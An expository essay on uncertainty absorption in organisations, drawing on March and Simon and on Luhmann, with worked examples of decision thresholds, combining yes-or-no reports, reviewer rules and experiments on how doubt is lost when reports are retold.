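# Uncertainty absorption in organisations, and whether automated systems can relieve decision-makers of it

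## What it means for an organisation to absorb uncertainty

Uncertainty absorption, a term from organisation theory, happens when someone draws a conclusion from uncertain evidence and passes on the conclusion without the evidence or the doubt. Suppose an inspector checking a town's footbridges finds rust at two joints of one bridge and cannot reach a third because the river is high. She writes in her notebook that the deck seems sound but deserves another look in spring. Her form offers only "safe" and "unsafe", and she ticks "safe". Her office copies the tick into a register. The head of maintenance counts forty such ticks and tells the council that all forty footbridges are safe, and the council spends the year's repair money on roads. Nobody lied, but the inspector's form left out the third joint, so the councillors don't know to ask about it.

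The American organisation theorists James March and Herbert Simon coined the term "uncertainty absorption" in their 1958 book *Organizations*. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann later made it central to his theory that organisations consist of decisions. Both accounts bear on whether software that compiles reports and pictures for people who must act relieves them of uncertainty or moves it to where they no longer see it.

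### Conclusions in place of evidence

March and Simon wrote about people in organisations as decision-makers with limited powers of perception and thought. They say uncertainty absorption occurs when people draw inferences from the material they have gathered and "the inferences, instead of the evidence itself, are then communicated" (quoted in Hansen and Borch, 2021, *The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine‐learning‐driven finance*). Their example is a survey in which staff collect questionnaires, edit them in several steps, and publish statistical tables.

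A completed questionnaire contains details that a table of results cannot. One respondent has crossed out an answer and changed it, another has ticked two boxes instead of one, and a third has written in the margin that the question makes no sense. A clerk has to assign each of these responses to a category or discard it. If the table then shows that, say, 62 per cent of respondents are satisfied, a reader cannot tell how many of those answers were clear and how many the clerk guessed.

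The reader of such a table is, in March and Simon's words, "severely limited in his ability to judge its correctness". He can ask whether the message looks plausible, whether it contradicts itself, and whether it fits with other messages. A councillor, for example, might notice that a bridge on the "safe" list also appears in a police log of closures. Beyond that, the reader has to trust the editing and accept the message "pretty much as it stands". Any interpretation he adds rests on his confidence in the source and what he knows of its biases. A head of maintenance who has no means of judging the bridge judges the inspector instead, and will read her tick differently if he knows she is cautious than if he knows she is three weeks behind schedule.

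March and Simon also concluded that whoever stands closest to the evidence gains influence, by settling what everyone further along will treat as fact. The inspector has no say over the town's budget, yet her tick helped to send the money to the roads. A later theory of power inside organisations offers indirect support at best, since it covers more than the writing of reports. As Hickson's *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations* summarises it, some departments have more say than others because they can cope with uncertainty, because nobody can easily replace them, and because other departments' work depends on theirs. The theory also suggests that absorbing uncertainty would give the inspector much less influence if the town could easily replace her, or if little else depended on the state of its footbridges.

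Formal rank can hide this influence. In *Die Paradoxie des Entscheidens* ("The paradox of deciding"), Luhmann remarks that staff let their superiors enjoy making decisions, although everyone, including the superiors, knows how far the preparation has steered them. According to him, office language labels only a few decisions as decisions, usually those made at the top, and this makes them seem more important than the many small decisions that prepared them.

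Organisations could not work without absorbing uncertainty, most plainly because people's attention is limited. *Organizaciones* (1962), a Spanish summary of March and Simon's book, explains that they started from the psychological premise that at any given moment only a small part of what a person remembers, and of their surroundings, influences what they do. A council given forty inspectors' notebooks would take in a fraction of them, and probably not the right fraction. Division of labour also depends on absorbing uncertainty. The town employs an inspector so that councillors need not learn about corrosion, and they would have to learn about it if she passed on everything she saw. Decisions also have deadlines. The council votes on the budget in winter, but the river will not fall until spring, and if the council has not reached a view on a bridge, it stays open in the meantime just as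 if someone had approved it.

Simon had a further reason, which was coordination. In a passage quoted in the newsletter article *designing aligned autonomy*, he says that departments may do better to share one set of assumptions even when the uncertainty would justify several. Agreed assumptions, he writes, "may be more effective than prediction". If the roads office plans for a closed bridge and the schools office for an open one, one of them has certainly wasted its work. This is a good argument for choosing a single assumption, but it gives no reason to forget that the assumption was a choice, and any error in a shared assumption affects every department at once.

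### Absorbing uncertainty and reducing it

Reducing uncertainty means learning something that makes the facts less doubtful, as the inspector would if she returned in spring with a boat and measured the third joint. When she ticks the box in winter, she absorbs the uncertainty, and the joint's condition remains as doubtful as before. The council can't easily tell the difference because it receives the same word in both cases.

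A little arithmetic shows how far the word and the facts can drift apart. Suppose the inspector is 95 per cent sure of each of the forty bridges, that this is the right degree of confidence, and that the condition of one bridge has no bearing on that of another. Then the expected number of unsound bridges is 40 × 0.05 = 2, and the probability that every one of them is sound is

0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13.

The statement "all forty footbridges are safe" is therefore far more likely to be false than true, although each tick behind it was reasonable. An inspector ticks "safe" when she thinks the probability that a bridge is safe is above her threshold. If she had written "95 per cent" on each form, the head of maintenance could have calculated how likely it was that all forty were safe, but he cannot do so from the ticks alone.

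Some writers do not distinguish between absorbing uncertainty and reducing it. In *Forms of uncertainty reduction*, the sociologist Aspers (2018) counts a decision by someone in authority as one way of reducing uncertainty, alongside the valuations that emerge in markets and the contests that produce winners and losers. He argues that a decision reduces uncertainty for the people it affects, at least until the next decision. This is true of uncertainty about what others will do. Once the council has declared the bridge open, a school can plan its walking route because the teachers know what the town will treat as settled, though they have learned nothing new about the steel. Aspers allows that uncertainty may sometimes "be transformed, rather than fundamentally reduced", and the footbridge looks like such a case, because the council's decision left the doubt about the joint unchanged.

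Absorption also differs from an older idea in economics. Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they cannot. As Hansen and Borch point out, March and Simon did not have the unknowable in mind. Someone could read all the questionnaires, but sending the table is more practical. As long as the inspector's notebook has been kept and someone knows where it is, a doubtful councillor can still recover what the form left out, which is not possible with Knight's uncertainty.

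Absorbing uncertainty can even add to it. Hansen and Borch quote Luhmann's point that each decision brings the prospect of further decisions, and with them new uncertainties. They found a version of this in finance, drawing on 182 interviews with people in the industry, 45 of whom applied machine learning to investment, trading or risk management. The models absorbed some of the uncertainty about markets, but firms became uncertain about the models themselves, since nobody could fully explain why some of them, especially neural networks, made the predictions they did. Such interviews can establish that practitioners see this effect, but not whether a firm ends up with more uncertainty than it had at the start.

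### Luhmann: from one decision to the next

Luhmann started out as an organisation theorist and kept returning to the subject while he built a general theory of society. His main work on organisations, published in English as *Organization and Decision* (Luhmann, 2018), has separate chapters on the paradox of decision-making, uncertainty absorption and decision premises, which together form a connected argument.

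Luhmann's account begins with the idea that a decision is a communication and nothing else, as Grothe-Hammer (2022) explains in *The Communicative Constitution of the World*. Most people instead think of a decision as an event in somebody's mind that the person then announces. For Luhmann, a director who has privately resolved to close a bridge has not yet decided anything as far as the organisation is concerned. Sending a memo would not be enough either. Åkerstrøm Andersen (2001), in *The Undecidability of Decision*, stresses that in this theory later communication settles what an earlier one meant, and whether it counted as communication at all. Whether a remark was a joke or an instruction, for example, depends on what colleagues do next.

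A decision, unlike other communications, also shows the alternatives it rejected. Grothe-Hammer borrows two examples from another Luhmann scholar, David Seidl. "I love you" conveys one content, while "I am going to employ candidate A and not candidate B" conveys a choice, so everyone who hears it learns that B was possible.

People take earlier decisions as given when they make later ones. Luhmann called an earlier decision used this way a decision premise, a term he took from Simon. In Simon's original use, according to *Putting the individual in the context of the organization*, a 2023 article on his school of thought, people higher up in an organisation supply the premises by setting a framework and leaving the particular choices within it to others. Luhmann sorted premises into three broad kinds: those that set out who reports to whom and who may give orders, those that set rules and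 goals, and those that concern who holds which posts. He also included premises that nobody ever decided, such as unspoken norms, which he regarded as the organisation's culture.

Premises matter for uncertainty because people no longer check them when they use them, a point that *Leadership in and of Family Companies*, a German-language review, quotes from Luhmann. The official who drafts the budget takes "safe" from the register without inspecting the bridge. The engineer who lets the road contract takes the budget as given, and the contractor who hires a crew takes the contract as given. At each step the earlier conclusion gets harder to revise, though nobody has learned anything more about the third joint. This is what Luhmann means by absorption. He called the service of absorbing uncertainty for others responsibility, and distinguished it from accountability, which is having to answer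 for errors. *Algorithmic responsibility without accountability* (Besio, Fedtke and colleagues, 2025) finds this distinction missing from debates about algorithms.

Anyone may still object, but objecting exposes them to criticism. Among friends, a person who dislikes a plan can just ignore it. In an organisation, Grothe-Hammer explains, only another decision can undo a decision, and colleagues can treat even ignoring one as a decision if trouble follows. Luhmann thought practically all behaviour at work could be treated as a decision, including turning up late. So an engineer who distrusts the tick on the form has to order a new inspection or close the bridge. Either way, he has made a decision of his own, with its own rejected alternative, and others can attack it. A colleague who goes along with the register is not exposed in this way.

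### Why he called decisions paradoxical

Luhmann arrived at the paradox in two ways. First, if the evidence fully determined the answer, there would be nothing left to decide; someone would only have to work it out. He quotes the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster: "Only those questions that are in principle undecidable, we can decide." People therefore decide only when reasons don't settle the answer, yet they afterwards present the decision as reasoned and intentional. Second, a decision fixes one option while keeping the rejected ones in sight, so when it is announced, people can ask why the choice did not go the other way.

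The second direction is time. Before a decision several courses are open, and afterwards there is only one, along with the knowledge that the decision could have gone otherwise. Luhmann calls this contingency, meaning that the outcome was neither necessary nor impossible. The same decision looks different to someone observing it beforehand than to someone observing it afterwards.

"Paradox" may seem a strong word here, since the council can have chosen the roads and also have been able to choose the bridges without any contradiction. Luhmann knew that logicians have little patience with such talk. He traced the concept to rhetoric, where speakers used paradoxes to shake an audience out of common sense, and it works in much the same way in his theory. The common sense under attack is the belief that a good decision is simply a correct one, reached by carefully weighing ends and means. The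 word isn't needed to make the point that when evidence leaves a question open, somebody has to settle it on some other basis.

Organisations cope with uncertainty by continuing to make decisions. Luhmann writes that a decision helps absorb uncertainty by making a commitment visible, even when it can neither predict nor determine the decisions that follow. Other people can then build on that commitment or reject it.

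### Where the two accounts part

March and Simon describe how information is edited as a series of people condense the evidence before it reaches a reader. Åkerstrøm Andersen traces this way of thinking to Claude Shannon's model of communication, in which a sender transmits a message through a channel to a receiver. He finds it again in a 1963 book by March and Richard Cyert, who called the organisation "an information-processing and decision-rendering system". Luhmann instead describes how an organisation continues from one decision to the next, and his account involves no transmission from a sender to a receiver.

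March and Simon's account differs from Luhmann's in unusual cases. If the inspector tossed a coin at her desk instead of going to the river, her tick would not absorb uncertainty in March and Simon's sense, because she would have inferred nothing from evidence. For Luhmann, it would absorb uncertainty as well as an honest tick, provided that the budget office accepted it. The accounts also differ over a careful and accurate summary that nobody ever uses. Its writer has absorbed uncertainty by March and Simon's account but not by Luhmann's, because no later decision took the summary as its premise.

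With March and Simon's account, one can compare the notebook with the form and list what was lost. Luhmann's theory does not allow this comparison. Åkerstrøm Andersen states as a rule of the method that the theorist observes how an organisation sees things and does not compare its view with the world. The theory therefore cannot be used to determine whether the bridge was safe, but it better explains why the register still lists the bridge as "safe" long after someone has begun to doubt the tick.

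### How far anyone has tested it

*Organizations* is among the most cited books in management research, with more than 25,000 citations in Google Scholar by 2019. For *An Empirical Assessment of the Influence of March and Simon's Organizations*, Anderson and Lemken (2019) read the passages that mention the book in 1,400 articles from eight leading management journals. Of the passages published since 1990, 50.5 per cent concerned two related topics, the limits of human cognition and the routines that organisations follow. Most of the citations were peripheral to the citing article's argument, and the proportion of peripheral citations was growing. The book contains more than a hundred propositions about behaviour in organisations, but Anderson and Lemken found "disturbingly few" attempts to test or criticise them. March and Simon added a new introduction to the second edition in 1993 but left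 the main text, including the propositions, unchanged.

This finding concerns the book as a whole. It means that the book's fame is not evidence for the idea of uncertainty absorption, though it does not show that the idea is wrong. Luhmann's version is harder still to test. Åkerstrøm Andersen acknowledges that the approach gives up explanations in order to observe more closely how organisations describe themselves. Luhmann did, however, intend at least one claim to be checkable by research, that people deal with a paradox by covering it with some other distinction. Anderson and Lemken's search was also limited, because it covered only articles in management journals that cite the book. It would miss the work of a psychologist who measures what people leave out when they retell a report but has never read March and Simon.

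## How a probability becomes a yes or a no

The footbridge inspector ticked "safe" because her confidence was above some threshold. The right threshold depends on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be, and a few lines of algebra are enough to find it.

### The threshold

Let p be the probability that a flood is coming. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, each measured against what the right answer would have cost. Someone who says yes pays F only if the flood stays away, so the expected cost of yes is (1 − p)F. Someone who says no pays M only if the flood comes, so the expected cost of no is pM. Yes is the cheaper answer when

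pM > (1 − p)F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M).

The fraction on the right is the threshold. It equals 50 per cent when the two mistakes are equally bad, and it falls as misses become worse relative to false alarms.

Suppose evacuating a town's low-lying riverside streets does 2 units of harm, whether or not the river floods. If it floods while people are still at home, the harm is 20 units, which is 18 more than if they had been evacuated in time. With F = 2 and M = 18, the threshold is 2/20, or 10 per cent.

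One evening the forecast gives a 15 per cent chance of a flood. Over a hundred such evenings, always evacuating would lead to 85 false alarms at a total cost of 170, while never evacuating would lead to 15 misses at a total cost of 270. The town should therefore evacuate, although there will usually be no flood. Residents who judge the forecaster by what happened will probably conclude that she raises too many false alarms.

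If the forecaster writes "flooding unlikely" instead of "15 per cent", the phrase is true, but a duty officer who reads it will decide not to act. Most people take "unlikely" to mean a probability below one half, and one half is the right threshold only where a miss is no worse than a false alarm. By choosing that word, the forecaster has in effect made the officer's decision, using a threshold that is wrong for this town.

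Information is also lost when the officer gets the answer right. A resident who hears only "evacuate" cannot tell whether the probability was 15 per cent and the threshold 10, or the probability 95 and the threshold 90. Even a resident who knows the threshold learns only that the probability was above it.

He cannot work out the assumed costs either, and people may disagree more about the costs than about the river. A councillor who thinks a miss costs 8 instead of 18 has a threshold of 2/10, or 20 per cent, and would keep everyone at home on the same forecast. If she and the officer argue only about whether to evacuate, they may well end up discussing rainfall, on which they agree, instead of the cost of a miss.

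The missing numbers matter again when somebody else uses the answer as a decision premise. Suppose the town has a hospital, and moving its patients is so dangerous that the harm from a false alarm there is 12. With M still at 18, the hospital's threshold is 12/30, or 40 per cent. At 15 per cent, the hospital should stay put even though the rest of the town evacuates. Its director can work this out from the forecast, but not from the town's yes alone.

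The formula also works backwards, from a threshold to the ratio of harms it implies. A town that evacuates at a 10 per cent chance of flooding but not at 9 is treating a miss as about nine times as bad as a false alarm, since M/F = (1 − t)/t for a threshold t. Officials may dislike weighing deaths against money wasted on buses and decline to put the ratio in writing, but they still commit themselves to one whenever they act.

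All of this assumes that the forecasts are well calibrated. If floods follow only 5 of every 100 forecasts of "15 per cent", evacuating on all of those evenings costs 190 and staying at home costs 90, so the officer would make the wrong choice even though his arithmetic was correct.

### Waiting as a third answer

Suppose a technician will read a gauge upstream in three hours, and the reading will settle whether to evacuate while there is still time to do so. Waiting costs 1 whatever the probability, mostly in overtime for the crews on standby. Waiting is better than staying at home when 18p is more than 1, which means p is above 1/18, or about 6 per cent. It is better than evacuating at once when 2(1 − p) is more than 1, which means p is below 50 per cent.

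When the probability is between about 6 and 50 per cent, the best answer is to wait. On the 15 per cent evening, waiting has an expected loss of 1, compared with 1.7 for evacuating immediately and 2.7 for staying at home. The original argument for evacuating held only because it left out the option of waiting.

Waiting helps most at the old threshold of 10 per cent, where an immediate yes and an immediate no both have an expected loss of 1.8. If the expected loss from waiting were higher than that, waiting would never be worthwhile. If it were 1.5, waiting would be the best choice only for probabilities between about 8 and 25 per cent.

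Real readings seldom settle a matter completely. Tsitsiklis's *Decentralized Detection*, a review of the mathematics of combining reports from many sensors, describes a more general case in which new reports arrive at each step and the person or machine at the centre can answer yes, answer no, or wait. Errors carry a penalty, and so does each step of delay. If the reports are independent of one another given the true answer, the best rule uses two thresholds. The centre combines all the reports so far into one measure of how strongly the evidence favours yes. It answers no if the measure is below the lower threshold, answers yes if it is above the upper one, and waits if it is in between.

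An officer who decides at once absorbs the uncertainty, whereas waiting for the gauge reduces it, provided a reading is on its way. An officer who defers with nothing to wait for has in effect said no without admitting it, because the residents are still in the low streets. A form that offers only "yes" and "no" creates the opposite problem, because people have to answer at a probability of 15 per cent when they should ask for a gauge reading.

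### Counting verdicts instead of weighing evidence

Decision-makers often combine several reports, and if each reporter has already turned a probability into a yes or a no, the combined conclusion can be badly wrong. The standard tool for combining evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Decision-makers start with the odds on the claim, which are 1 to 1 if its probability is one half, and multiply them by the likelihood ratio of each new piece of evidence.

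Suppose a walker is overdue and has taken either the north path or the south path. Both are equally likely at first, and searching the wrong path first would be equally bad either way, so the threshold for choosing north is 50 per cent. Two hikers think they glimpsed her jacket on the north path, but the light was poor, so each sighting is only 1.5 times as probable if she went north as if she went south. On the south path, a ranger found a glove with her initials in it. This find is 20 times as probable if she went south, so its likelihood ratio for north is 1/20.

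Each hiker, reasoning alone, gets odds of 1.5 to 1, or 60 per cent, and reports "north". The ranger gets odds of 1 to 20, or about 5 per cent, and reports "south". On a show of hands north wins by two to one. The evidence taken together gives odds of

1 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1/20 = 0.1125,

which is a probability of 0.1125/1.1125, or about 10 per cent. A search leader who counts hands sends the team up the wrong path nine times out of ten. Averaging the three probabilities would at least have pointed her south, but with a figure of 42 per cent, which makes a strong case look like a close one.

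The leader can avoid this mistake without holding the glove. As Tsitsiklis points out, likelihoods are sufficient statistics, meaning that they preserve everything in the evidence that bears on the question. A ranger who radios "twenty to one for south" has passed on a conclusion in place of evidence, as March and Simon described, but the leader has lost nothing she needs to choose a path. She cannot check the number, though, so she can't tell from it whether the ranger misread the initials.

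We can multiply likelihood ratios only if the reports are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know which path the walker took, one report makes another neither more nor less probable. If the second hiker was only repeating what the first had told him, his report adds nothing, and the probability of north drops to about 7 per cent. The correction is small here because both sightings were weak, but it can be much larger. Starting from even odds, ten independent reports with a ratio of 1.5 each would raise the probability to 98 per cent, while ten repetitions of one such report would raise it only to 60 per cent.

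Chamberland and Veeravalli (2007), in *Wireless Sensors in Distributed Detection Applications*, consider it reasonable to assume independence when errors come from each sensor's own limited accuracy. They warn that the assumption may fail when an outside disturbance affects several sensors together, as fog on the hillside would affect both hikers. Without the assumption, finding the best rule soon becomes computationally intractable.

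A majority vote is sometimes the best way to combine yes-or-no reports. Chamberland and Veeravalli give the example of identical sensors that each receive one of two opposite signals, blurred by the sensor's own random noise, and transmit only whether the reading was positive or negative. If the two signals are equally likely beforehand, no rule is more accurate than a majority vote, because every report carries the same weight.

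When reporters differ in reliability, the leader can weight each verdict by how often that reporter says "north" when that is true and how often when it is false. This would help her if rangers were generally better witnesses than hikers, but she still would not know that this ranger had found a glove today.

### Two reviewers

Organisations often handle fallible judgement by asking for a second opinion, and then they need a rule for when the two opinions differ. The economists Sah and Stiglitz built a small model of this in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985). In the model, projects are either good or bad. A reviewer accepts a good project with probability p₁ and a bad one with a lower probability p₂, and tells colleagues only the verdict, even if she knows more. In what they call a hierarchy, both reviewers must approve a project. In a "polyarchy", either can approve it,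 even if the other has rejected it.

If two reviewers each accept a project with probability p, independently of each other, both accept it with probability p² and at least one does with probability p(2 − p). Suppose each reviewer accepts 80 per cent of good projects and 30 per cent of bad ones. Requiring both approvals lets through 0.8² = 64 per cent of the good projects and 0.3² = 9 per cent of the bad. Requiring only one lets through 96 per cent of the good and 51 per cent of the bad. Compared with using a single reviewer, requiring both approvals accepts fewer bad projects (false alarms) but rejects more good ones (misses), and requiring only one of the two does the reverse.

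The two rules give different results only when the reviewers disagree, so the choice between them depends on those cases. The reviewers disagree about a good project with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, and about a bad one with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If half of all projects are good, a project they disagree about is good with probability 0.32/0.74, or about 43 per cent.

If a good project earns 1 and a bad one loses 1, the threshold formula gives a threshold for accepting of 50 per cent. A split project's probability of being good is below that, so the organisation should require both approvals. If a good project earns 2 and a bad one still loses 1, the threshold is 1/3, and one approval should be enough. The table gives the average gain per project considered, before the cost of reviewing, and includes two larger arrangements.

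| Rule | Good accepted | Bad accepted | Gain if good earns 1, bad loses 1 | Gain if good earns 2, bad loses 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 30% | 0.250 | 0.650 |
| Both of two | 64% | 9% | 0.275 | 0.595 |
| Either of two | 96% | 51% | 0.225 | 0.705 |
| Majority of three | 90% | 22% | 0.340 | 0.788 |
| Either of two pairs, each pair unanimous | 87% | 17% | 0.349 | 0.784 |

Two reviewers do worse than one if the wrong rule combines their decisions. When the stakes are equal, approving a project if either reviewer accepts it earns less than relying on a single reviewer. When good projects earn double, requiring both reviewers to accept also earns less than relying on one.

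The right rule also depends on how strict the reviewers are. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1984) shows that with equal stakes and equal numbers of good and bad projects, "either" beats "both" whenever p₁ + p₂ is less than 1. The reviewers above are lenient (0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1), which is why requiring a second approval helped. Stricter reviewers, who accept 60 per cent of good projects and 10 per cent of bad ones, would earn 0.325 per project under "either" and only 0.175 under "both". A manager who sees only verdicts, with no record of how earlier ones turned out, cannot tell how strict her reviewers are.

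*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extended the model to committees in which k of n members must approve. Majority rule is best when members are as likely to reject a good project as to accept a bad one and a project chosen at random would on average just break even. If bad projects are common or damaging enough that the average project would make a loss, this favours requiring more approvals. If members are also more likely to reject good projects than to accept bad ones, that favours requiring fewer, and the best rule depends on the relative size of the two effects.

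In the last row of the table, two pairs of reviewers each get a chance to approve, and a pair approves only when both members agree. This arrangement makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single reviewer. Sah and Stiglitz show that by stacking such arrangements, an organisation of fallible people could come as close as it liked to perfect decisions, and that only the cost of reviewing prevents it. The result requires the reviewers' errors to be independent, and four people who have read the same faulty summary will tend to make the same mistakes.

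The model also keeps p₁ and p₂ fixed while the rule changes. Sah and Stiglitz acknowledge that an organisation's structure generally affects when people approve. A reviewer who knows that a colleague must sign after her has some reason to let doubtful cases through. If the colleague trusts that she was careful, the second signature is worth less than the table suggests.

### What a one-bit message loses

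Engineers have studied the same problem since the 1980s as distributed or decentralised detection, originally for radar. Sending full readings from scattered stations was expensive, so each station compressed its reading into a short message, which could be as short as a single bit, a yes or a no. A "fusion centre" then made the final decision from these messages. A system that compresses its readings can never do better than one that pools them in full, and the engineers wanted to know how much worse it does.

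In one standard case, yes-or-no reports keep most of the information in the readings behind them. Mezghani, Antreich and Nossek (2010), in *Multiple Parameter Estimation With Quantized Channel Output*, analysed sensors that pick up a weak signal in bell-curve noise. If each sensor reports only whether its reading was above or below the middle, the reports keep 2/π, or about 64 per cent, of the Fisher information in the full readings. Fisher information determines how precisely anyone can estimate the signal. About 157 of these one-bit sensors would match 100 that sent their full readings. If each sensor sends three bits, enough for eight different messages, the reports keep about 96 per cent, and about 104 sensors would be enough.

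The pattern seems general. Chamberland and Veeravalli report that in most detection problems the first few bits carry nearly all the useful information. *Optimal Scalar Quantization for Parameter Estimation* (2013) finds that the loss shrinks exponentially as the number of bits grows. Willett and Swaszek (1995), in *On the Performance Degradation from One-Bit Quantized Detection*, derive a lower limit on the efficiency of an optimised one-bit detector.

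Engineers often conclude from results like these that many crude sensors are better than a few detailed ones. If only 99 bits can be sent, the figures from Mezghani and colleagues imply that 99 one-bit sensors provide about as much information as 63 full readings, while 33 three-bit sensors provide about as much as 32. The reasoning is sound where transmission capacity is limited and sensors are cheap, but in an office it usually costs less to add detail to a report than to add an observer. The town has one inspector for each bridge, and a second would cost a salary, whereas printing eight boxes on the form instead of two would cost almost nothing.

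Unanimous verdicts can also be less informative than they look. Mezghani and colleagues found that in their one-bit case, a stronger signal makes the estimate of its strength worse beyond a certain point, so a little more noise would help. Disagreement between sensors reveals how strong the signal is, but when the signal is strong, nearly every sensor sends the same bit, and the fusion centre cannot distinguish a reading that just cleared the threshold from one far above it.

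The 64 per cent also depends on choosing a good threshold, and the obvious choice can be a bad one. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2022), in *Communication-constrained hypothesis testing*, counted how many observations a statistician needs to decide between two hypotheses when each observation reaches her as a short message. If the senders choose their one-bit messages well, the number rises by at most a logarithmic factor. If each sender reports whichever hypothesis looks more likely to him, the number can roughly square.

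Their proof uses a three-outcome example that can be retold as a story. Suppose a company suspects that an underground tank is leaking and sends inspectors to test one well each. If the tank leaks, 1 per cent of wells will contain a tracer dye, 51 per cent will be cloudy and 48 per cent clear. If the tank is sound, no well will contain dye, half will be cloudy and half clear.

An inspector who reports the more likely hypothesis says "leak" both when he finds dye, which is conclusive, and when his well is cloudy, which is very weak evidence. Head office then receives "leak" from 52 per cent of inspectors if the tank leaks and from 50 per cent if it does not. It would need nearly 6,800 wells to reduce the sum of the probabilities of a miss and a false alarm to 10 per cent. If inspectors instead reported only whether they had found dye, which also takes one bit per well, 230 wells would be enough.

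Even when the tank leaks, 99 inspectors in 100 will report "no dye", so the report is a very poor verdict on the tank. Tsitsiklis notes that, in general, the best messages may be "very poor when viewed as local decisions". An organisation that asks each member for their best judgement may therefore get worse information than one that asks each for a particular fact. He adds that when there are only a few sensors, it can help to give them different thresholds, even if the sensors are identical. With many sensors, a common threshold works almost as well on a yes-or-no question.

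Letting each sender choose from a few more possible messages also helps here. In the bound that Pensia and colleagues prove, the logarithmic factor is divided by the number of messages available to each sender. For a problem that needs a thousand full observations, the natural logarithm is about 7. Ignoring constants, seven possible messages would therefore remove the penalty, and three bits can encode eight.

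The favourable result for short messages applies only to questions with two answers. When the statistician has to pick one hypothesis out of many, she may need a number of short messages proportional to the number of hypotheses, whereas the number of full observations she would need grows only with its logarithm. Asking forty inspectors for a yes or no may be reasonable when the question is whether a tank is leaking, but it is a poor way to find out which of a thousand pipes is leaking, even if each inspector can adapt his message to the ones before it.

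### Verdicts in a chain

In the engineers' basic arrangement, every sensor reports directly to the centre. Offices more often work in a chain, where each person combines the verdict from below with their own evidence and passes a new verdict up. Short chains do well, and Tsitsiklis shows that a supervisor with her own evidence and one junior's verdict can do at least as well as a supervisor with two juniors' verdicts and no evidence of her own.

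A long chain of people who pass on only a yes or no can lose most of the information they hold. Suppose each of 101 people has a private clue that is right 60 per cent of the time, and that yes and no start out equally likely. If they all report to one desk that follows the majority, its answer is right about 98 per cent of the time. If they instead report along a line, the first person passes on the verdict her clue suggests. If the second person's clue agrees, he passes on the same verdict. If it disagrees, the two clues cancel out and he lets the verdict stand. The third person and everyone after her are in the same position as the second. The 100 later clues therefore have no effect, and the final verdict is the first person's, which is right 60 per cent of the time.

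Better rules would improve on this a little, but Tsitsiklis reports that if there is a cap on how strong any single clue can be, no rule can bring the probability of error in a chain of one-bit verdicts below some fixed level, however long the chain. When everyone reports directly to the centre, by contrast, the probability of error falls exponentially as their number grows. A chain does worse because a single bit cannot convey a degree of confidence. Either one clue is enough to overturn the verdict, in which case a misleading clue will sometimes overturn a correct one, or it is not enough, and further clues no longer improve the verdict. Without a cap, the probability of error can shrink towards zero, though generally much more slowly than with direct reports. Everyone in this model honestly passes on exactly the verdict that the rule requires.

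## How doubt is lost as reports pass from person to person

A chain of yes-or-no verdicts can lose most of its information even when everyone follows the best available rule. Reports in organisations consist mostly of words, so the people who pass them on can mention a doubt or leave it out. Some leave it out to keep the report short for a busy reader, and others because a superior won't like it. Even if the doubt stays in the text, it can be lost when a later reader treats an estimate as a fact. These three causes call for different remedies, and the quality of the evidence about them varies widely.

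### What people leave out when they retell something

Psychologists have long studied retelling by having people pass a message along a chain. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) used this method to study a disputed risk, with 15 chains of up to ten people. The first person in each chain read media articles on the benefits and harms of triclosan, a common antibacterial agent. Each person then told the next about it in open conversation.

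In one typical chain, the first speaker made 30 separate points. The second speaker repeated 13 of them, and 3 reached the end, all distorted. Later speakers introduced 7 new points, 2 of which also reached the end. The chains also became less alike. On average, 53 per cent of the points made by the first speaker in one chain were missing from the first speaker's account in another, and by the tenth position the figure was 87 per cent.

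The tone of the message lasted better than its content. People passed on negative statements more often than positive ones, so the negative share grew along the chain. Speakers who considered triclosan risky tended to drop the reassuring statements, although this correlation was weak (0.25). Listeners moved their own opinion towards the tone of what they heard (0.55). The last person in such a chain therefore has an opinion about triclosan but almost no information to check it against.

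Going back to the source may not undo this. In Jagiello and Hills (2018), *Bad News Has Wings*, 154 people in 14 chains passed along messages about nuclear energy or food additives, starting from articles with equal numbers of positive and negative statements. The messages about nuclear energy became more negative along the chain, while those about food additives showed no reliable trend. At the sixth position, the researchers split each chain between two readers and gave one of them the original articles as well as the latest message. The readers who received the articles distorted far fewer statements (20 per cent against 61), but their messages about nuclear energy were not significantly less negative than the other readers' messages. With only seven chains per topic, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement.

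People sometimes pass on reassurance more readily than alarm. *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain 'Danger' in network experiments* describes experiments in which participants could send "safe" or "danger" signals to their neighbours in a network, and false reassurances spread faster than true warnings. In a related experiment, *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger* found that false reassurances spread further than true warnings in the first round, but that warnings spread further after that. Whether reports drift towards alarm or reassurance seems to depend on the topic and on people's recent experiences.

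These experiments tracked facts and tone. The best evidence on doubt itself comes from *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information* (Graeber, Noy and Roth, 2025). In this study, 540 people listened to spoken forecasts about house prices in an unnamed American city and the revenue of an unnamed retailer, then recorded their own versions for somebody else. The researchers varied whether the forecast predicted a rise or a fall and, separately, how reliable it was. In some unreliable versions, the speaker stumbled, cited poor sources and admitted to having no credentials. Others changed only a few words, such as "will" to "might". The people retelling the forecasts could earn a bonus for moving listeners' beliefs as far as the original would have. Another 1,510 people then heard either an original or a retelling.

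Roughly nine in ten retellings gave the direction of the forecast, but only 30 to 45 per cent, depending on who coded them, gave any sign of its reliability. People who heard a retelling were about 35 per cent less sensitive to the forecast's direction than people who heard the original, and about 90 per cent less sensitive to its reliability. Those who heard the originals changed their minds twice as much after a reliable forecast as after an unreliable one, while those who heard retellings changed their minds by almost the same amount after either.

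Retelling made unreliable forecasts seem more reliable and reliable ones less so. An organisation that loses its doubts this way therefore also loses its good reasons for confidence. If one footbridge inspector has measured every joint and another has glanced at the deck from the riverbank, people who hear their findings second-hand will tend to think both inspectors are fairly sure.

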